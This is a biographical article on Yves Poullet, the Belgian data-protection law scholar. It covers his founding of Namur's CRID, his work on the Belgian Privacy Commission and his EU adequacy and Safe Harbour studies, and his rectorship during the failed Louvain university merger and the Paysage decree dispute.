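# Yves Poullet: Belgian scholar of information technology law, founder of the CRID and rector of Namur

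## How did a specialist in bank guarantees come to found a centre for computer law?

Yves Poullet is a Belgian jurist who has spent most of his career at the University of Namur, a Jesuit-founded university in French-speaking Belgium. The university was called the Facultés universitaires Notre-Dame de la Paix (FUNDP) until his term as rector. In 1979 he founded the university's Centre de Recherches Informatique et Droit (CRID), a centre for research on computing and law, which he directed for 31 years. His main subject is data protection law, the rules on when and how organisations may collect, use and pass on information about identifiable people. He also served on Belgium's privacy regulator for 12 years.

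| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1979–2010 | Founding director of the CRID |
| 1982–2017 | Professor at the Namur law faculty |
| 1989–1996, 2000–2006 | Dean of the law faculty |
| 2000–2012 | Associate professor, University of Liège |
| 2010–2017 | Rector of the University of Namur |
| From 2017 | Professor emeritus at Namur; associate professor, Catholic University of Lille |

Most of these dates come from the University of Namur's staff profile, *Yves Poullet*, which is the only source for the dates of the two deanships. *Yves Poullet, un homme à multiples facettes* (Degrave, De Terwangne and colleagues, 2018), a warm tribute, is the other full account of his career. Two of the four people who wrote it, Cécile de Terwangne and Robert Queck, held senior posts under him at the CRID, so their praise should carry somewhat less weight.

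### Why databases worried lawyers

Information technology law spans the older branches of law. In *Informatique et droit*, the opening essay of a book for the CRID's twentieth anniversary, Lefebvre and Montero (1999) found it in contract law (deals concluded over networks), criminal law (computer fraud), intellectual property (programs and databases), court procedure, public administration and even employment law, because of telework. The field was much narrower in its early days, when lawyers argued about contracts between computer suppliers and their customers, whether software counted as property, and what to do with very large files of personal data.

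The files caused the most public alarm. A computer could search millions of records and match one department's against another's, while a paper record had to be looked up by hand in the office that held it. Warusfel (2020), in *Quelques jalons pour une histoire du droit de l'informatique*, traces the French debate to a study day in January 1969, where Guy Braibant, of the Conseil d'État, argued that machines should record only what the administration strictly needed and that people should be able to see their own entries. In 1974 *Le Monde* caused a scandal with its report on Safari, a plan to connect public databases, and in January 1978 France passed its first law on the subject.

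The same worry arose in Belgium at about the same time. In March 1976 Vansteenkiste, a member of parliament, proposed in *Proposition de loi tendant à préserver la vie privée* to limit what he regarded as public bodies' excessive use of data. Very little followed. De Terwangne writes in *La nouvelle loi belge de protection des données à caractère personnel* that the country went from pioneer to latecomer. Belgium signed the Council of Europe's data protection convention in 1982 but had no general privacy law until December 1992.

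Poullet was in this debate before the CRID existed. In *Informatique et vie privée*, Poullet and Berleur (1977) published an 83-page commentary on a Belgian privacy bill and compared it with foreign laws. Jacques Berleur was a Jesuit priest with an engineering degree who had taught at Namur since 1972, mainly on computing and society. Their chapter was part of a book about a possible regional economic database that covered the economic, computing, legal and socio-political sides of the project, a mix close to the one the CRID would adopt two years later.

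### The thesis on bank guarantees

Poullet took a degree in philosophy and a doctorate in law at the Université catholique de Louvain (UCL). The University of Namur research portal dates the doctorate to 30 June 1982 and gives the thesis title as *Essai sur la nature juridique des garanties de paiement bancaire* (an essay on the legal nature of bank payment guarantees). The same year, he won the prize of FIEDA, a European federation for business law. His profile gives the winning thesis's title as "Automatic bank guarantee in international trade", presumably the same work.

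The best-known guarantee of this kind is the first-demand guarantee. In an invented example, a Belgian firm sells a turbine abroad for €1,000,000. The buyer worries about a botched delivery, so the seller's bank promises to pay the buyer up to €100,000 on first demand. When the turbine arrives, the buyer declares it defective and calls on the guarantee, while the seller insists that it runs perfectly. The bank checks that the demand has the form the guarantee requires, without trying to find out who is right. It then pays the €100,000 and recovers the sum from the seller. If the seller was right, it must sue the buyer to get the money back.

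An ordinary surety owes only what the debtor owes, so it could have answered that the turbine worked. But the bank's promise is independent of the sale, and courts generally let the bank refuse to pay only in cases such as plain fraud. The question in the thesis title is therefore what sort of obligation can secure a debt without depending on it.

The dates show that Poullet hardly changed fields. When UCL awarded his doctorate, he had already been running the CRID for more than two and a half years. A year before the doctorate, he and Pierre Poullet had reviewed ten years of Belgian and French case law on computer contracts in *Les contrats informatiques* (Poullet and Poullet, 1981). This was business law too. According to Warusfel, the French debate began when the Paris courts held IBM liable for supplying a publisher with an unsuitable computer and failing to advise it properly. A commercial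 lawyer could take up computer law through such cases without giving up his earlier work, and Poullet never dropped the older subject. His profile still lists the law of bank guarantees as an area of expertise.

### A centre for a subject that did not exist

The CRID first appeared in public on 25 and 26 September 1979, at a Namur conference called "Banques de données, entreprises et vie privée" (data banks, companies and privacy). According to Degrave and colleagues, the audience came from universities, business and public administration. The Faculty of Law, the Faculty of Economic, Social and Management Sciences, and the Institute of Computer Science backed the centre. According to the tribute, Poullet saw very early that the problems needed all three. A lawyer who wants to regulate a database has to know things that a law faculty doesn't teach, namely what the machine can do with the data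 and what the company or ministry that pays for it hopes to gain.

Lefebvre and Montero describe a small team that had only just formed around Poullet. Degrave and colleagues give no budget or headcount for those years. Berleur's role is also unclear. The tribute does not mention him, but in *Ceci n'est pas un éméritat*, a speech from February 2018, Poullet (2017) thanks Berleur and three other men for having trusted him. The 1977 study is firmer evidence that the two worked together, and they continued to do so. Hermanns (1983), a computing student at Namur, wrote a thesis on computerising lawyers' offices, *Un cahier des charges général pour l'informatisation des cabinets d'avocats*. Berleur supervised it, and Hermanns thanks Poullet for his constant help. Berleur became rector the following year.

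The CRID's members recall it as an early centre, and Degrave and colleagues call it one of the very first to take an interest in the law of information technology. Warusfel's history broadly supports this, though Pierre Catala had set up an institute at Montpellier in 1968, eleven years before the CRID. Catala's institute first worked on legal information retrieval, the use of computers to store and search court decisions, while the CRID was early in studying what law should do about computers.

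The founders named the centre "Informatique et Droit" (computing and law) rather than "Droit de l'informatique" (computer law) because, as Lefebvre and Montero explain, no such branch of law existed at the start of the 1980s. Poullet continued to doubt that one should exist, and in a 1992 lecture titled "Does computer law exist?" he argued against a separate body of rules made to fit the technology. In a passage that Warusfel quotes, he said he wanted to study how the uses of these technologies challenge the law and how the law responds. He still held this view in the 2018 speech, where he said that stretching old concepts to cover new facts often works. Contract law, for example, accepts an electronic signature as the "functional equivalent" of a handwritten one. But he thought intellectual property law had gone much too far by treating software and databases as "works", a concept meant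 for something else.

In his own centre's anniversary book, Lefebvre and Montero were less sure. They agreed that ordinary law could handle most computer questions, but thought open networks such as the internet had changed this, because legislators now kept passing special rules on personal data, software, databases and electronic signatures. They did not go so far as to call computer law an independent field, though they saw more and more signs that it was.

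### What the CRID did up to 2010

Poullet's favourite subjects were privacy and civil liberties, but the centre also worked on electronic commerce, intellectual property, telecommunications, e-government, computer crime and expert systems for legal work. By its thirtieth anniversary, in January 2010, it had four main fields: liberties and privacy, e-commerce, intellectual property and electronic communications. *An Information Society for All* (2010), the conference programme posted by the German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, gives an idea of the centre's daily work. Jean-Marc Dinant, who headed a unit on technology and security, and Jean-Philippe Moiny spoke about who controls social networks. Maria Iglesias and Caroline Ker compared shared ownership in software and in biotechnology. Thierry Léonard, an outside lawyer, asked whether the purpose principle, which forbids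 using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, was an illusion or a real defence.

The CRID published its research in a book series, the *Cahiers du CRID*, which had reached its sixteenth number by 1999. It also carried out commissioned studies in teams. For example, *Etude ayant pour objet une analyse juridique de l'impact des Nouvelles Technologies* (Antoine, de Villenfagne and colleagues, 2000) has eight authors, including Poullet.

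The centre also taught people already at work, through a certificate in information security management, Infosafe, and a continuing education programme, JuriTIC. One of its study days, *L'ouverture des réseaux Wifi au public* (2009), dealt with the risks of opening wifi networks to the public. Romain Robert, a CRID researcher, explained the liability of whoever runs the network. A speaker from the telephone company Belgacom covered the security and regulation of its hotspots, and Luc Beirens of the federal computer crime unit discussed how to react to abuse.

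According to the tribute by Degrave and colleagues, Poullet as dean launched a postgraduate programme in the law and management of information and communication technologies, now a specialised master's degree. They say that he understood the need for it "avant tout le monde" (before everyone else), that it succeeded at once, and that it is unique in French-speaking Belgium. They also report that the European Commission recognised the centre as a centre of excellence.

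### Professor, dean and supervisor

Poullet's profile lists him as full professor at Namur from 1982 to 2017, which is probably slightly simplified. An early article lists him as doctor of law, director of the CRID and *chargé de cours*, a lecturer's rank, so he must have become full professor later. He taught internet regulation and the law of new technologies alongside comparative law, commercial law and Roman law. He also taught at Liège from 2000 to 2012. From 2004 to 2008 he chaired a joint doctoral commission he had set up for the law faculties of UCL, Saint-Louis and Namur.

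The tribute describes a lecturer who walked up and down the hall looking for a student willing to answer him, preferably with some cheek, and who told his classes that he himself had once cooked eggs at the back of the lecture room. These are fond memories in a book meant to honour him, not an assessment of his teaching.

According to Degrave and colleagues, Poullet supervised theses on privacy, intellectual property, telecommunications and electronic contracts because the subject was new and Namur had few professors. Sometimes he was a novice in the technical detail of a student's topic. They count that as an advantage, because he questioned the logic of rules that specialists had stopped noticing. They admit that he was hard to get hold of. Doctoral students learned to offer to travel with him to meetings in Brussels, which gave them fifty minutes to talk without a telephone. According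 to his profile, he was a supervisor or jury member for more than 40 theses in several countries, but it gives no separate figure for each role. He and Marc Verdussen co-supervised A. Lachapelle's doctorate on respect for fundamental rights when authorities process information for tax purposes.

### Associations and journals

Poullet also helped build the organisations through which the new specialists met. According to both the profile and the tribute, he helped start the Belgian Association for Computer Law (ABDI) and founded the European Telecoms Forum and two university networks, FIRILITE and ECLIP.

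An outside account of FIRILITE, the Federation of International Research Institutes on Law and Information Technology, makes its founding look more collective. Warusfel writes that several research teams set it up together on 30 June 1985, with its seat in Brussels. The six members were Namur, Montpellier, Amsterdam's Free University, Hanover, Oslo and an institute for legal documentation in Florence. In practice they dealt with one another mostly in pairs, and the federation dissolved in 2019.

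ECLIP was the more ambitious scheme. Poullet dates it to 2000 and describes it as a partnership between the CRID and centres in Norway, Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom, which worked together on EU research projects. The plan, which he still called a dream in 2018, was to merge them into a single legal entity, the first inter-university research centre in the EU, able to compete with the multinational consultancies and to let young researchers move between countries.

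By 1984 the Namur team had a review, *Droit de l'informatique*. Poullet (1984) wrote about Belgium's national register, the state's database of its own staff and a new advisory commission on privacy in an article there, *A propos de deux banques de données publiques*. French specialists joined the editorial board, and in 1988 the review moved to Paris under a longer title. Poullet sat on the new board with two young Namur researchers, Xavier Thunis and Bernard Amory. This account comes from Warusfel, who was not from Namur but joined the board that year, so he is not a fully independent source. Poullet now chairs the editorial board of a Belgian journal, the *Revue du Droit des Technologies de l'Information*.

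### From CRID to CRIDS

Shortly before he became rector, Poullet completed a merger he had long wanted. The CRID joined with two other Namur groups, CITA, which studied the social effects of technology and which Berleur had co-directed, and GRICI, which worked on communication and the internet. They became the Centre de Recherche Information, Droit et Société (CRIDS). Herveg (2021), in *Introduction*, dates the formal union to 2009, but the January 2010 programme still lists Poullet as director of the CRID and Claire Lobet as director of CITA, for a closing session on why the disciplines needed one another.

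The merger brought in sociologists, anthropologists, philosophers and communication scholars to work beside the lawyers. This may have been a bigger change than the tribute by Degrave and colleagues implies, since it presents the CRID as interdisciplinary from the start. In 2018 Poullet said that people at the CRID compared views "entre juristes" (among lawyers), and that the other human sciences came in gradually with the CRIDS. He thought that contact between disciplines should make each one's own terms clearer, and he did not want them all to share a common language, a sort of Esperanto.

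The CRIDS now has six research units. Four continue the CRID's legal fields almost unchanged. A fifth studies digital literacy, including how schools teach children about algorithms and robots. The sixth studies the values that designers build into information systems, and develops methods for debating those choices while a system is still being designed. Law remains the largest part, but the disciplines alongside it have changed. In 1979 they were economics and computing. *Time to Re-shape the Digital Society*, the CRIDS's call for papers for the fortieth anniversary, lists the centre's fields as law, communication and media education, and philosophy and ethics.

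## What did he do as a privacy regulator and international adviser?

While he ran the CRID, Poullet sat for 12 years on Belgium's privacy regulator, the Commission for the Protection of Privacy (Commission de la protection de la vie privée). He also wrote studies for the European Commission and for the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg human rights organisation separate from the EU. In nearly all of these roles he could only make recommendations.

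### A regulator with few powers

The law of 8 December 1992 gave the Privacy Commission a mainly advisory role. According to *L'autorité de contrôle : "vues" de Bruxelles* (Degrave, 2018), the Commission could issue opinions and recommendations, on its own initiative or at the request of a parliament or government, and could mediate complaints. It could not fine anyone or order a company to delete a file. It could report a case to the public prosecutor, and its president could go to court, but the Commission went to court only once, against Facebook in 2015.

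The EU's 1995 data protection directive called for stronger national authorities that could investigate, ban a particular use of data or order its erasure, and bring legal proceedings. When Belgium wrote the directive into national law, parliament left the Privacy Commission much as it was. Poullet criticised this in a 1999 article in the *Revue française d'administration publique*, which Degrave quotes. He thought Belgium was probably the only member state to have made this choice and found it hard to justify under the directive. He wrote that the authority could bark but had no way to make anyone respect the law.

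He did think advice was useful. Legislators can't write a detailed rule for every database, he argued, so they set a few principles and leave an authority to work out solutions case by case. But he also saw that the directive was shifting the work from checking databases before they started to policing them afterwards, which is hard to do without the power to issue orders.

According to a committee report of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Privacy Commission itself described difficulties in carrying out its tasks in its activity report for 1999–2001, and this inspired a bill to extend its powers, Giet's *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 december 1992* (2002). The power to fine came only with the GDPR, which caps fines at €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. In 2018 Belgium replaced the Privacy Commission with a Data Protection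 Authority that could impose these fines. Degrave, writing in a book in Poullet's honour, finds his 1999 article strikingly modern, and later law did adopt his position on this point.

### His years as a member

Neither the university profile nor the tribute gives the dates of his membership, but two lists of candidates narrow them down. The government proposed two names for each seat, and parliament chose one for a renewable six-year term. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Nomination de membres de la Commission* (1991) covers an early version of the Privacy Commission, which parliament had set up under a law on social security data. It lists Poullet as first choice for a substitute member's seat and Berleur as first choice for the full member's seat reserved for a computer specialist.

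The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Commission de la protection de la vie privée* (2004) lists Poullet as second choice for the lawyer's seat and for a substitute computer specialist's seat, the latter an odd role for a law professor. Neither list records the vote. In 1991 his seat had been the one for people who managed data in the private sector. Two six-year terms make 12 years, and he was working on opinions in 1997 and 2002, so he probably served from the early 1990s until about 2004. A Chamber document shows that he was later approved for a reserve list of experts for the new Data Protection Authority.

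### Two opinions

The 1997 opinion dealt with a bill, drafted by the justice minister, that would let investigators identify the holder of an unlisted number and trace and intercept calls, on mobile phones, fax and email as well as on ordinary lines. Poullet and Bart De Schutter, a Brussels law professor, were the rapporteurs. In the Commission de la protection de la vie privée's *Avis n° 09/97 du 20 mars 1997* (1997), the members accepted that fighting crime required such measures but objected to several details. For instance, the bill allowed a police officer to demand an unlisted number in cases of "extreme urgency" and tell the prosecutor within 24 hours. The members thought the prosecutor could make every such request if the telephone company had to answer faster.

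They worried more about how the bill would affect the telephone companies' own records. The companies kept data on calls to send bills and settle disputes. Keeping it for investigators too would be a new use with its own risks to customers, and the members wanted the law to fix how long the data could be kept for this purpose. They also opposed letting the government decide by decree how companies must open their networks to interception. They wanted parliament to settle the technical means by law, or failing that, to see the decree before it took effect. One possible method was key escrow, in which people who encrypt messages leave a copy of the key with a third party, who can give it to a court. The opinion cites a Belgian report that had found compulsory escrow excessive.

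Poullet was the only rapporteur for the Commission de la protection de la vie privée's *Avis n° 07/2002 du 11 février 2002*. It concerned a bill to create a central register of businesses, the Banque-Carrefour des Entreprises, which would give each business one number for its dealings with the state. The bill affected privacy because it defined a business so broadly that it covered people in the liberal professions and even a private person who occasionally employed someone.

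The register could also hold any data likely to affect a business's rights and duties under tax, social and economic law. The members pointed out in their opinion that in tax matters this could cover almost anything. They feared a "mammoth" database and wanted something closer to an index, which officials would use to find out which office held a file before requesting it from that office. They proposed new wording for one clause. They also insisted that no office should get more from the national population register through the new system than it could get directly.

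An opinion belongs to all the members, so it is hard to tell which passages are Poullet's. Still, the 2002 text has a lot in common with his academic work. It starts from the purpose of the database and treats a vague purpose as the main defect, because nobody can judge which data are necessary without knowing what they are for.

### What counts as adequate protection abroad

A company could get around strict EU rules by sending its customer files to a country without such rules and using them there. To prevent this, the 1995 directive let personal data leave the EU only if the destination ensured an "adequate" level of protection, apart from some exceptions and special contracts. The directive did not explain "adequate" very well. Writing from Australia, Waters (1999) said in *Assessing adequacy* that for more than five years nobody had been clear about what the Europeans meant by it.

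The CRID produced a method for assessing whether the level of data protection is adequate. Poullet's profile describes him as the main author of the European Commission's 1998 report on adequacy, but the publication records don't show his exact share. *Elaboration d'une méthodologie pour évaluer l'adéquation du niveau de protection* (Havelange, Burkert and colleagues, 1996) has six authors, with Poullet fifth. Two years later, the European Commission's *Preparation of a methodology for evaluating the adequacy* (1998) appeared under an English version of that title, as an annex to the annual report of the EU's data protection regulators. These are very probably the same study. A CORDIS notice, *Methodology for evaluation of data protection*, confirms that the method already existed when the Commission invited bids to test it, and Greenleaf (1998), in *European Commission test adequacy of our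 privacy laws*, dates the invitation to September 1997. As head of the centre, Poullet may well have led the work, but his own profile is the only source for that.

Four consultants, including Waters, then tested the method on six countries. Meanwhile the regulators in the Article 29 Working Party published their own test in *Transfers of personal data to third countries* (1998). They reasoned that rules protect people only if organisations follow them, so a country had to pass on both the content of its rules and their enforcement. For content, they set out six basic principles.

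| Principle | What the foreign rules must require |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the data for a specific purpose, and for nothing incompatible with it |
| Quality and proportionality | Keep the data accurate, and hold no more than the purpose needs |
| Transparency | Tell people who is using their data and why |
| Security | Protect the data in proportion to the risk |
| Access, correction and objection | Let people see and correct their data, and in some cases object to its use |
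| Onward transfer | Send the data on only to places that also protect it adequately |

The regulators judged enforcement by its results and did not demand a copy of the European system, with its independent authorities. They wanted most organisations to obey the rules, and anyone with a complaint to be able to get an independent investigation quickly and cheaply. If an organisation had broken the rules, the victim should be able to obtain compensation. The regulators treated these requirements as a starting point and expected to ask for more when a transfer carried more risk.

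They tried the test on the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, which more or less covered the first five principles. But the convention did not restrict onward transfers, so a company could use a member country as a "staging post" for sending data to a country with no protection. It also did not oblige countries to set up a body to investigate complaints.

It is uncertain how much of this test came from Namur. The regulators must have known the study, since it appeared as an annex to their annual report, but they presented their paper as a synthesis of three of their own earlier papers. According to his profile, Poullet later assessed several countries for the European Commission, including Switzerland, Australia, Japan and, in 2010, the United States. The Commission itself decided whether a country passed.

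### The Safe Harbour study

The United States was the hardest case because it had no general privacy law for companies. In July 2000 the European Commission accepted a substitute called Safe Harbour. An American company could join by publishing a privacy policy that promised to follow seven principles and declaring to the US Department of Commerce that it complied. European firms could then send it personal data. If it broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could pursue it for deception.

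In 2003 the European Commission hired a team to find out whether the Safe Harbour decision worked. The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* names the team as Jan Dhont, María Verónica Pérez Asinari and Poullet of the CRID, helped by Joel Reidenberg of Fordham University and Lee Bygrave of the University of Oslo. The University of Namur's record credits the resulting *Safe Harbour Decision Implementation Study* (2004) only to Dhont and Pérez Asinari.

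The European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004) describes the study's design. On 3 November 2003, the Department of Commerce's list had 401 companies. The researchers examined the certification pages, then compared the privacy policies of a random tenth of the companies, about 40, with the principles. They also studied eight dispute settlement schemes and sent questions to companies, public bodies and consumer groups. Nobody audited the companies, because the European Commission had no power to require an audit. The study therefore measured what the companies promised, and their actual behaviour could have been better or worse. The promises mattered because the FTC could act only against a company that had made one.

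Every policy the team reviewed had at least a minor defect. Many did not clearly offer people a choice about whether their data was passed on, and some let people see only their contact details. The researchers also found that Safe Harbour gave companies a reason to be vague, because they were liable for what they promised, so a clear policy exposed them to more risk. The Department of Commerce spent one business day checking a declaration.

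Employees' data had particularly weak protection. Companies named the FTC as the body that could hear complaints about it, but the researchers doubted that the agency had jurisdiction. Companies could instead choose a panel of European regulators, but most that did so did not promise to follow its advice.

The researchers attributed much of this to confusion about the rules rather than bad faith, and thought better guidance would help. They also criticised their own side, because five European data protection authorities had not answered the questionnaire.

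European Commission officials accepted most of the findings. They were concerned that relatively few companies had policies reflecting all seven principles, and they asked the Department of Commerce to do more checks and the FTC to do more investigations. They also suggested that the lack of complaints might be some sign of compliance. This was weak evidence, because the study had found that people would need to do extensive research just to learn how to complain.

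Two other studies make the findings more credible. Reidenberg had reported an "abysmal level of implementation" in 2001, though he also helped with the 2004 study, so the two are not independent. In 2008 the Australian consultant Chris Connolly found that 1,109 of the 1,597 entries on the list were current members and only 348 met even the most basic requirements. The World Privacy Forum, a critic of the scheme, saw no sign that its management had improved between the three studies.

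On 6 October 2015 the EU Court of Justice annulled the Safe Harbour decision in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The ruling dealt mainly with US authorities' access to Europeans' data, which Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. The Namur study had dealt with a different problem, so it should not be credited with the annulment. Poullet has one documented link to the case. Degrave notes that Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the Court, cited Poullet's 1999 article on data protection authorities in a footnote.

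### Profiling

The regulators had also noticed that the 1981 convention had no rules on profiling, the automated use of data about people to place them in categories or predict their behaviour. An insurer might find, for example, that people who shop late at night have more car accidents, and raise the premium of a careful driver who shops late. Her rights to see and correct her own data would not help her much, because everything the insurer knows about her is accurate and it may have found the pattern in anonymous records.

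Poullet worked on the convention for many years. In *Report on the application of data protection principles*, Poullet and Dinant (2004) advised the convention's consultative committee on what the internet meant for the committee's future work. *Report on the lacunae of the Convention for the protection of individuals* (Dinant, de Terwangne and Moiny, 2010), written with Poullet as a collaborator, examined the gaps in the convention that new technology had created.

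Between those two reports, he and other CRID researchers wrote one on profiling. They divided profiling into three steps, in which an organisation collects large amounts of data, searches them for correlations, and applies the result to a particular person. This let them consider safeguards at each step, including the early ones, where the data might not identify anyone.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a non-binding recommendation on profiling in November 2010. It asked governments to ensure that organisations told people they were being profiled and why, and that people could object to significant decisions based only on a profile, with some exceptions.

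Machine learning soon made the subject harder, because it can find patterns that nobody specified in advance and that the systems' owners struggle to explain. Poullet and Benoît Frénay, a Namur computer scientist, wrote a report on updating the recommendation. Poullet's profile gives its date as 2019 in one place and 2020 in another. He also served as rapporteur when the consultative committee discussed the new text. The ministers adopted the text in November 2021. It focuses particularly on "high-risk" profiling, for example when the results seriously affect a person.

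The profile of Poullet credits him with writing both the 2010 recommendation and the report behind it. He may have drafted parts of the recommendation, but government representatives on the committee negotiated the text and the ministers made the final decision.

### Summits, UNESCO and other countries' laws

His other international work is harder to assess, because most of it appears only in the University of Namur profile. But Degrave and colleagues also report that he sat on the Legal Advisory Board of the European Commission's department for the information society and chaired its group on access to information.

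He represented Belgium at both phases of the World Summit on the Information Society, the United Nations conference on internet access and governance, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. His profile incorrectly gives 2006 as the date of the Tunis meeting.

Poullet worked on a 2009 report about human rights and ethics in the information society for the Council of Europe and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He belongs to the French-speaking Belgian commission for UNESCO. According to his profile, he was also nominated as vice-chair of the agency's Information for All Programme and as chair of its working group on information ethics.

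In 2020 he represented Belgium in the talks between governments on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The profile describes this text as awaiting adoption by the Council of Europe's ministers, perhaps through confusion with the profiling recommendation.

Poullet also lists among his activities drafting the EU's data protection and e-commerce directives, and data protection laws in Belgium, Niger and Burkina Faso. The profile does not specify which provisions he worked on or who asked him. The tribute mentions ties between the CRID and the University of Ouagadougou, in Burkina Faso's capital, so he plausibly had a role there, though its nature is unclear. As an outside expert, he could have supplied wording or commented on drafts, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the directives, and each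 country's legislators had to decide on its laws.

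## What happened at the University of Namur while he was rector?

Poullet became rector in September 2010. A rector heads the university and represents it to ministers and other universities, but is normally one of its professors and needs colleagues' support. According to the University of Namur, all staff and students can now vote for the rector, whom the general assembly then appoints for a four-year term. Poullet served for seven years, which doesn't fit four-year terms, so the rules were probably different in his time.

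The University of Namur is legally a non-profit association, and its general assembly makes the biggest decisions. Three months after Poullet took office, the assembly had to decide whether Namur should remain a separate university.

### The merger he inherited

A 2004 decree had grouped the French-speaking universities into three academies. UCL, Namur, the Facultés universitaires Saint-Louis in Brussels and the FUCaM, a small Catholic university in Mons, formed the Académie Louvain. In March 2007 the four announced that they would merge into a new university called UCLouvain, a name UCL has since adopted.

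In October 2009, De Munck (2009) called the merger certain. All four universities had approved the outline of its governance, and the launch was set for September 2010. In February 2010, they postponed the launch by a year. According to Charlier and Molitor (2015), in *Les projets de fusion dans l'enseignement supérieur en Hainaut et dans le Luxembourg*, the FUCaM's rector told his board that UCL's representatives had felt uneasy when they read the legal text that lawyers had drafted from the governance plan. They feared a rigid institution in which UCL would find it hard to develop.

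The plan was a kind of confederation in which each of the four universities would keep much of its freedom. The three smaller universities had often taken a common position in the talks and had sometimes made UCL change its own. When Poullet became rector, the project was running late and UCL had begun to doubt it.

### Six votes short

The other three universities approved the merger on 15 and 16 December 2010. The FUCaM assembly was unanimous apart from one abstention. Namur's vote on 17 December stopped the merger, although most of its assembly was in favour. *Fin de partie* (2011), an article in the Belgian monthly *L'appel*, gives the figures.

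| University | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | 66% | Approved |
| Namur | 68% | Rejected, because it needed 80% |

Support for the merger was thus slightly higher at Namur than at UCL, whose result would not have met Namur's 80% threshold. According to L'appel, Namur needed 80% to change its purpose as an association, but the Délégation du personnel de l'UCL (2011), which represented UCL's staff, wrote that Namur needed it to dissolve the association before joining the new university.

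The percentage fits a reported count of 30 votes to 14. If only those 44 votes counted, the 80% threshold required at least 36 votes in favour, so the merger fell six short.

### The arguments for and against

Money was one reason to merge. Before the vote, UCL's student assembly, the AGL, explained the funding system to its members. The government shared out a fixed sum among the universities, about three quarters of it according to student numbers. A university lost money if its numbers stayed level while the others grew, so each had to compete for students. To encourage mergers, the government offered to lift the ceilings on the number of students it would pay for. Charlier and Molitor report that UCL later expected €11 million from this between 2013 and 2016 for merging with the FUCaM alone.

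UCL also wanted to recruit more widely. According to notes of a 2012 debate (FFUE, 2012), Jean Hilgers of UCL said that Louvain-la-Neuve had already taken all the students it could from its own province, Walloon Brabant, and needed access to Brussels and the rest of Wallonia. Some professors hoped that a bigger university would do better in international rankings. The two smallest partners had a defensive reason, according to L'appel. If the government grouped universities by region instead, Saint-Louis might have to join the secular Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), and the FUCaM might have to join the University of Mons.

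The critics mostly worried about power. According to L'appel, they thought UCL's proposed governance was too centralised, and many wanted to settle their differences with UCL before it "ate" them. Others asked which courses would move to another town. Some disliked the pursuit of rankings and thought a university should first serve the public. Critics also objected to an all-Catholic university as such, on the grounds that it would harden the old division between Catholic and secular institutions when they could have worked together.

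These arguments circulated at four universities, and we can't tell from them why 14 people in Namur voted no. But later events in Mons suggest that the fear of centralisation was reasonable. UCL's rector, Bruno Delvaux, visited his FUCaM counterpart two days after the Namur vote, and the two universities soon agreed to merge on their own. In January 2011 Delvaux and a vice-rector told UCL's academic council to drop the founding documents of the four-way plan, which had delegated wide powers to each member. A FUCaM board member asked for a guarantee that Mons could remain a full university after 2015 if the merger went badly, and UCL refused. However, FUCaM had only about 1,250 students and was negotiating alone, while Namur, with about 5,000 students and two allies, had obtained better terms.

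### Where Poullet stood

Poullet supported the merger, according to Jean-Paul Lambert, the rector of Saint-Louis. In *Le Soir* of 23 December 2010, quoted by Charlier and Molitor, Lambert said that Poullet was "openly" urging Namur to accept the original plan. If Namur did so within two or three months, the separate deal between UCL and the FUCaM would lapse. This account is second-hand, but Lambert was describing a public position in a national newspaper, and Poullet could easily have corrected him. If Lambert was right, the new rector lost his first big vote even though more than two thirds of the assembly sided with him.

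Namur asked for another vote. UCL refused, and it also turned down a three-way merger. Charlier and Molitor think the result in Namur had freed UCL's leaders from a form of governance they had never really wanted. If so, winning over six more people in Namur might not have been enough by then.

The split left resentment in Namur and Brussels. It also helped the minister for higher education, the Socialist Jean-Claude Marcourt, who wanted to group institutions by region regardless of their religious background. A former negotiator complained to L'appel in June 2011 that the universities had opened "un boulevard" (a clear path) for Marcourt. Charlier and Molitor agree that Marcourt's plan looked unrealistic while the Catholic merger was advancing but quite achievable once the merger had failed.

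### The quarrel over the Paysage decree

Marcourt's draft decree put every institution into one or more of five regional groupings, or *pôles*, depending on where it taught. A *pôle* would bring together universities, art schools and *hautes écoles*, the colleges that provide most higher education outside the universities. A single body for all of French-speaking Belgium, the Académie de recherche et d'enseignement supérieur (ARES), would sit above the *pôles*.

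Namur stood to gain from this. It had 5,824 students in 2012, about a fifth of UCL's 28,824, yet it would be the leading university in a pole of 14,659 students. UCL would lead only the pole of Walloon Brabant, the fourth largest of the five, and its sites in Brussels and Hainaut would belong to poles centred on other universities. Bernard Rentier, the rector of Liège, admitted the imbalance in a speech that September, *Discours de rentrée académique* (Rentier, 2012). He said that the poles made good sense in Liège, Namur and Mons, but that UCL's worry was understandable.

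In December 2012 UCL devoted a special issue of its staff newspaper, La Quinzaine, to the draft. In *Un nouveau paysage pour les universités* (2012), Delvaux called on "toutes les forces vives" of the university to mobilise against it. Probably in January 2013, Poullet and four other rectors answered the special issue point by point in a sixteen-page *Lettre ouverte au recteur de l'Université catholique de Louvain*. The other signatories were Lambert, Rentier, Calogero Conti of Mons and Didier Viviers of the ULB.

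| UCL's objection | The five rectors' reply |
|---|---|
| Sealed regional poles would end the freedom to choose partners | A university can belong to several poles, and a pole can work with partners anywhere. UCL would be in three |
| ARES would put universities under political control | Its board would propose both its president and its secretary general |
| Six universities, five poles and ARES would make twelve competitors | The poles and ARES would have only the powers that their members delegated to them |
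| The new structures would cost €3.75 million a year | Most of this money already paid for the bodies that ARES would replace |
| UCL would be shut into Walloon Brabant | No university could open a site outside its legal area before the decree either |

The rectors were right that several criticisms concerned an old draft. Under that earlier version, the minister appointed both the president and the chief administrator of ARES, so the fear of political control was reasonable. The rectors who had stayed in the talks got this changed. They and the students also got the year of study put back into the text, after the minister had planned to replace it with a looser credit system.

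Their argument about the cost was weaker. They denied that the €3.75 million was new investment, but also wrote that each pole would get an additional €250,000 a year. For five poles that makes €1.25 million, a third of the total.

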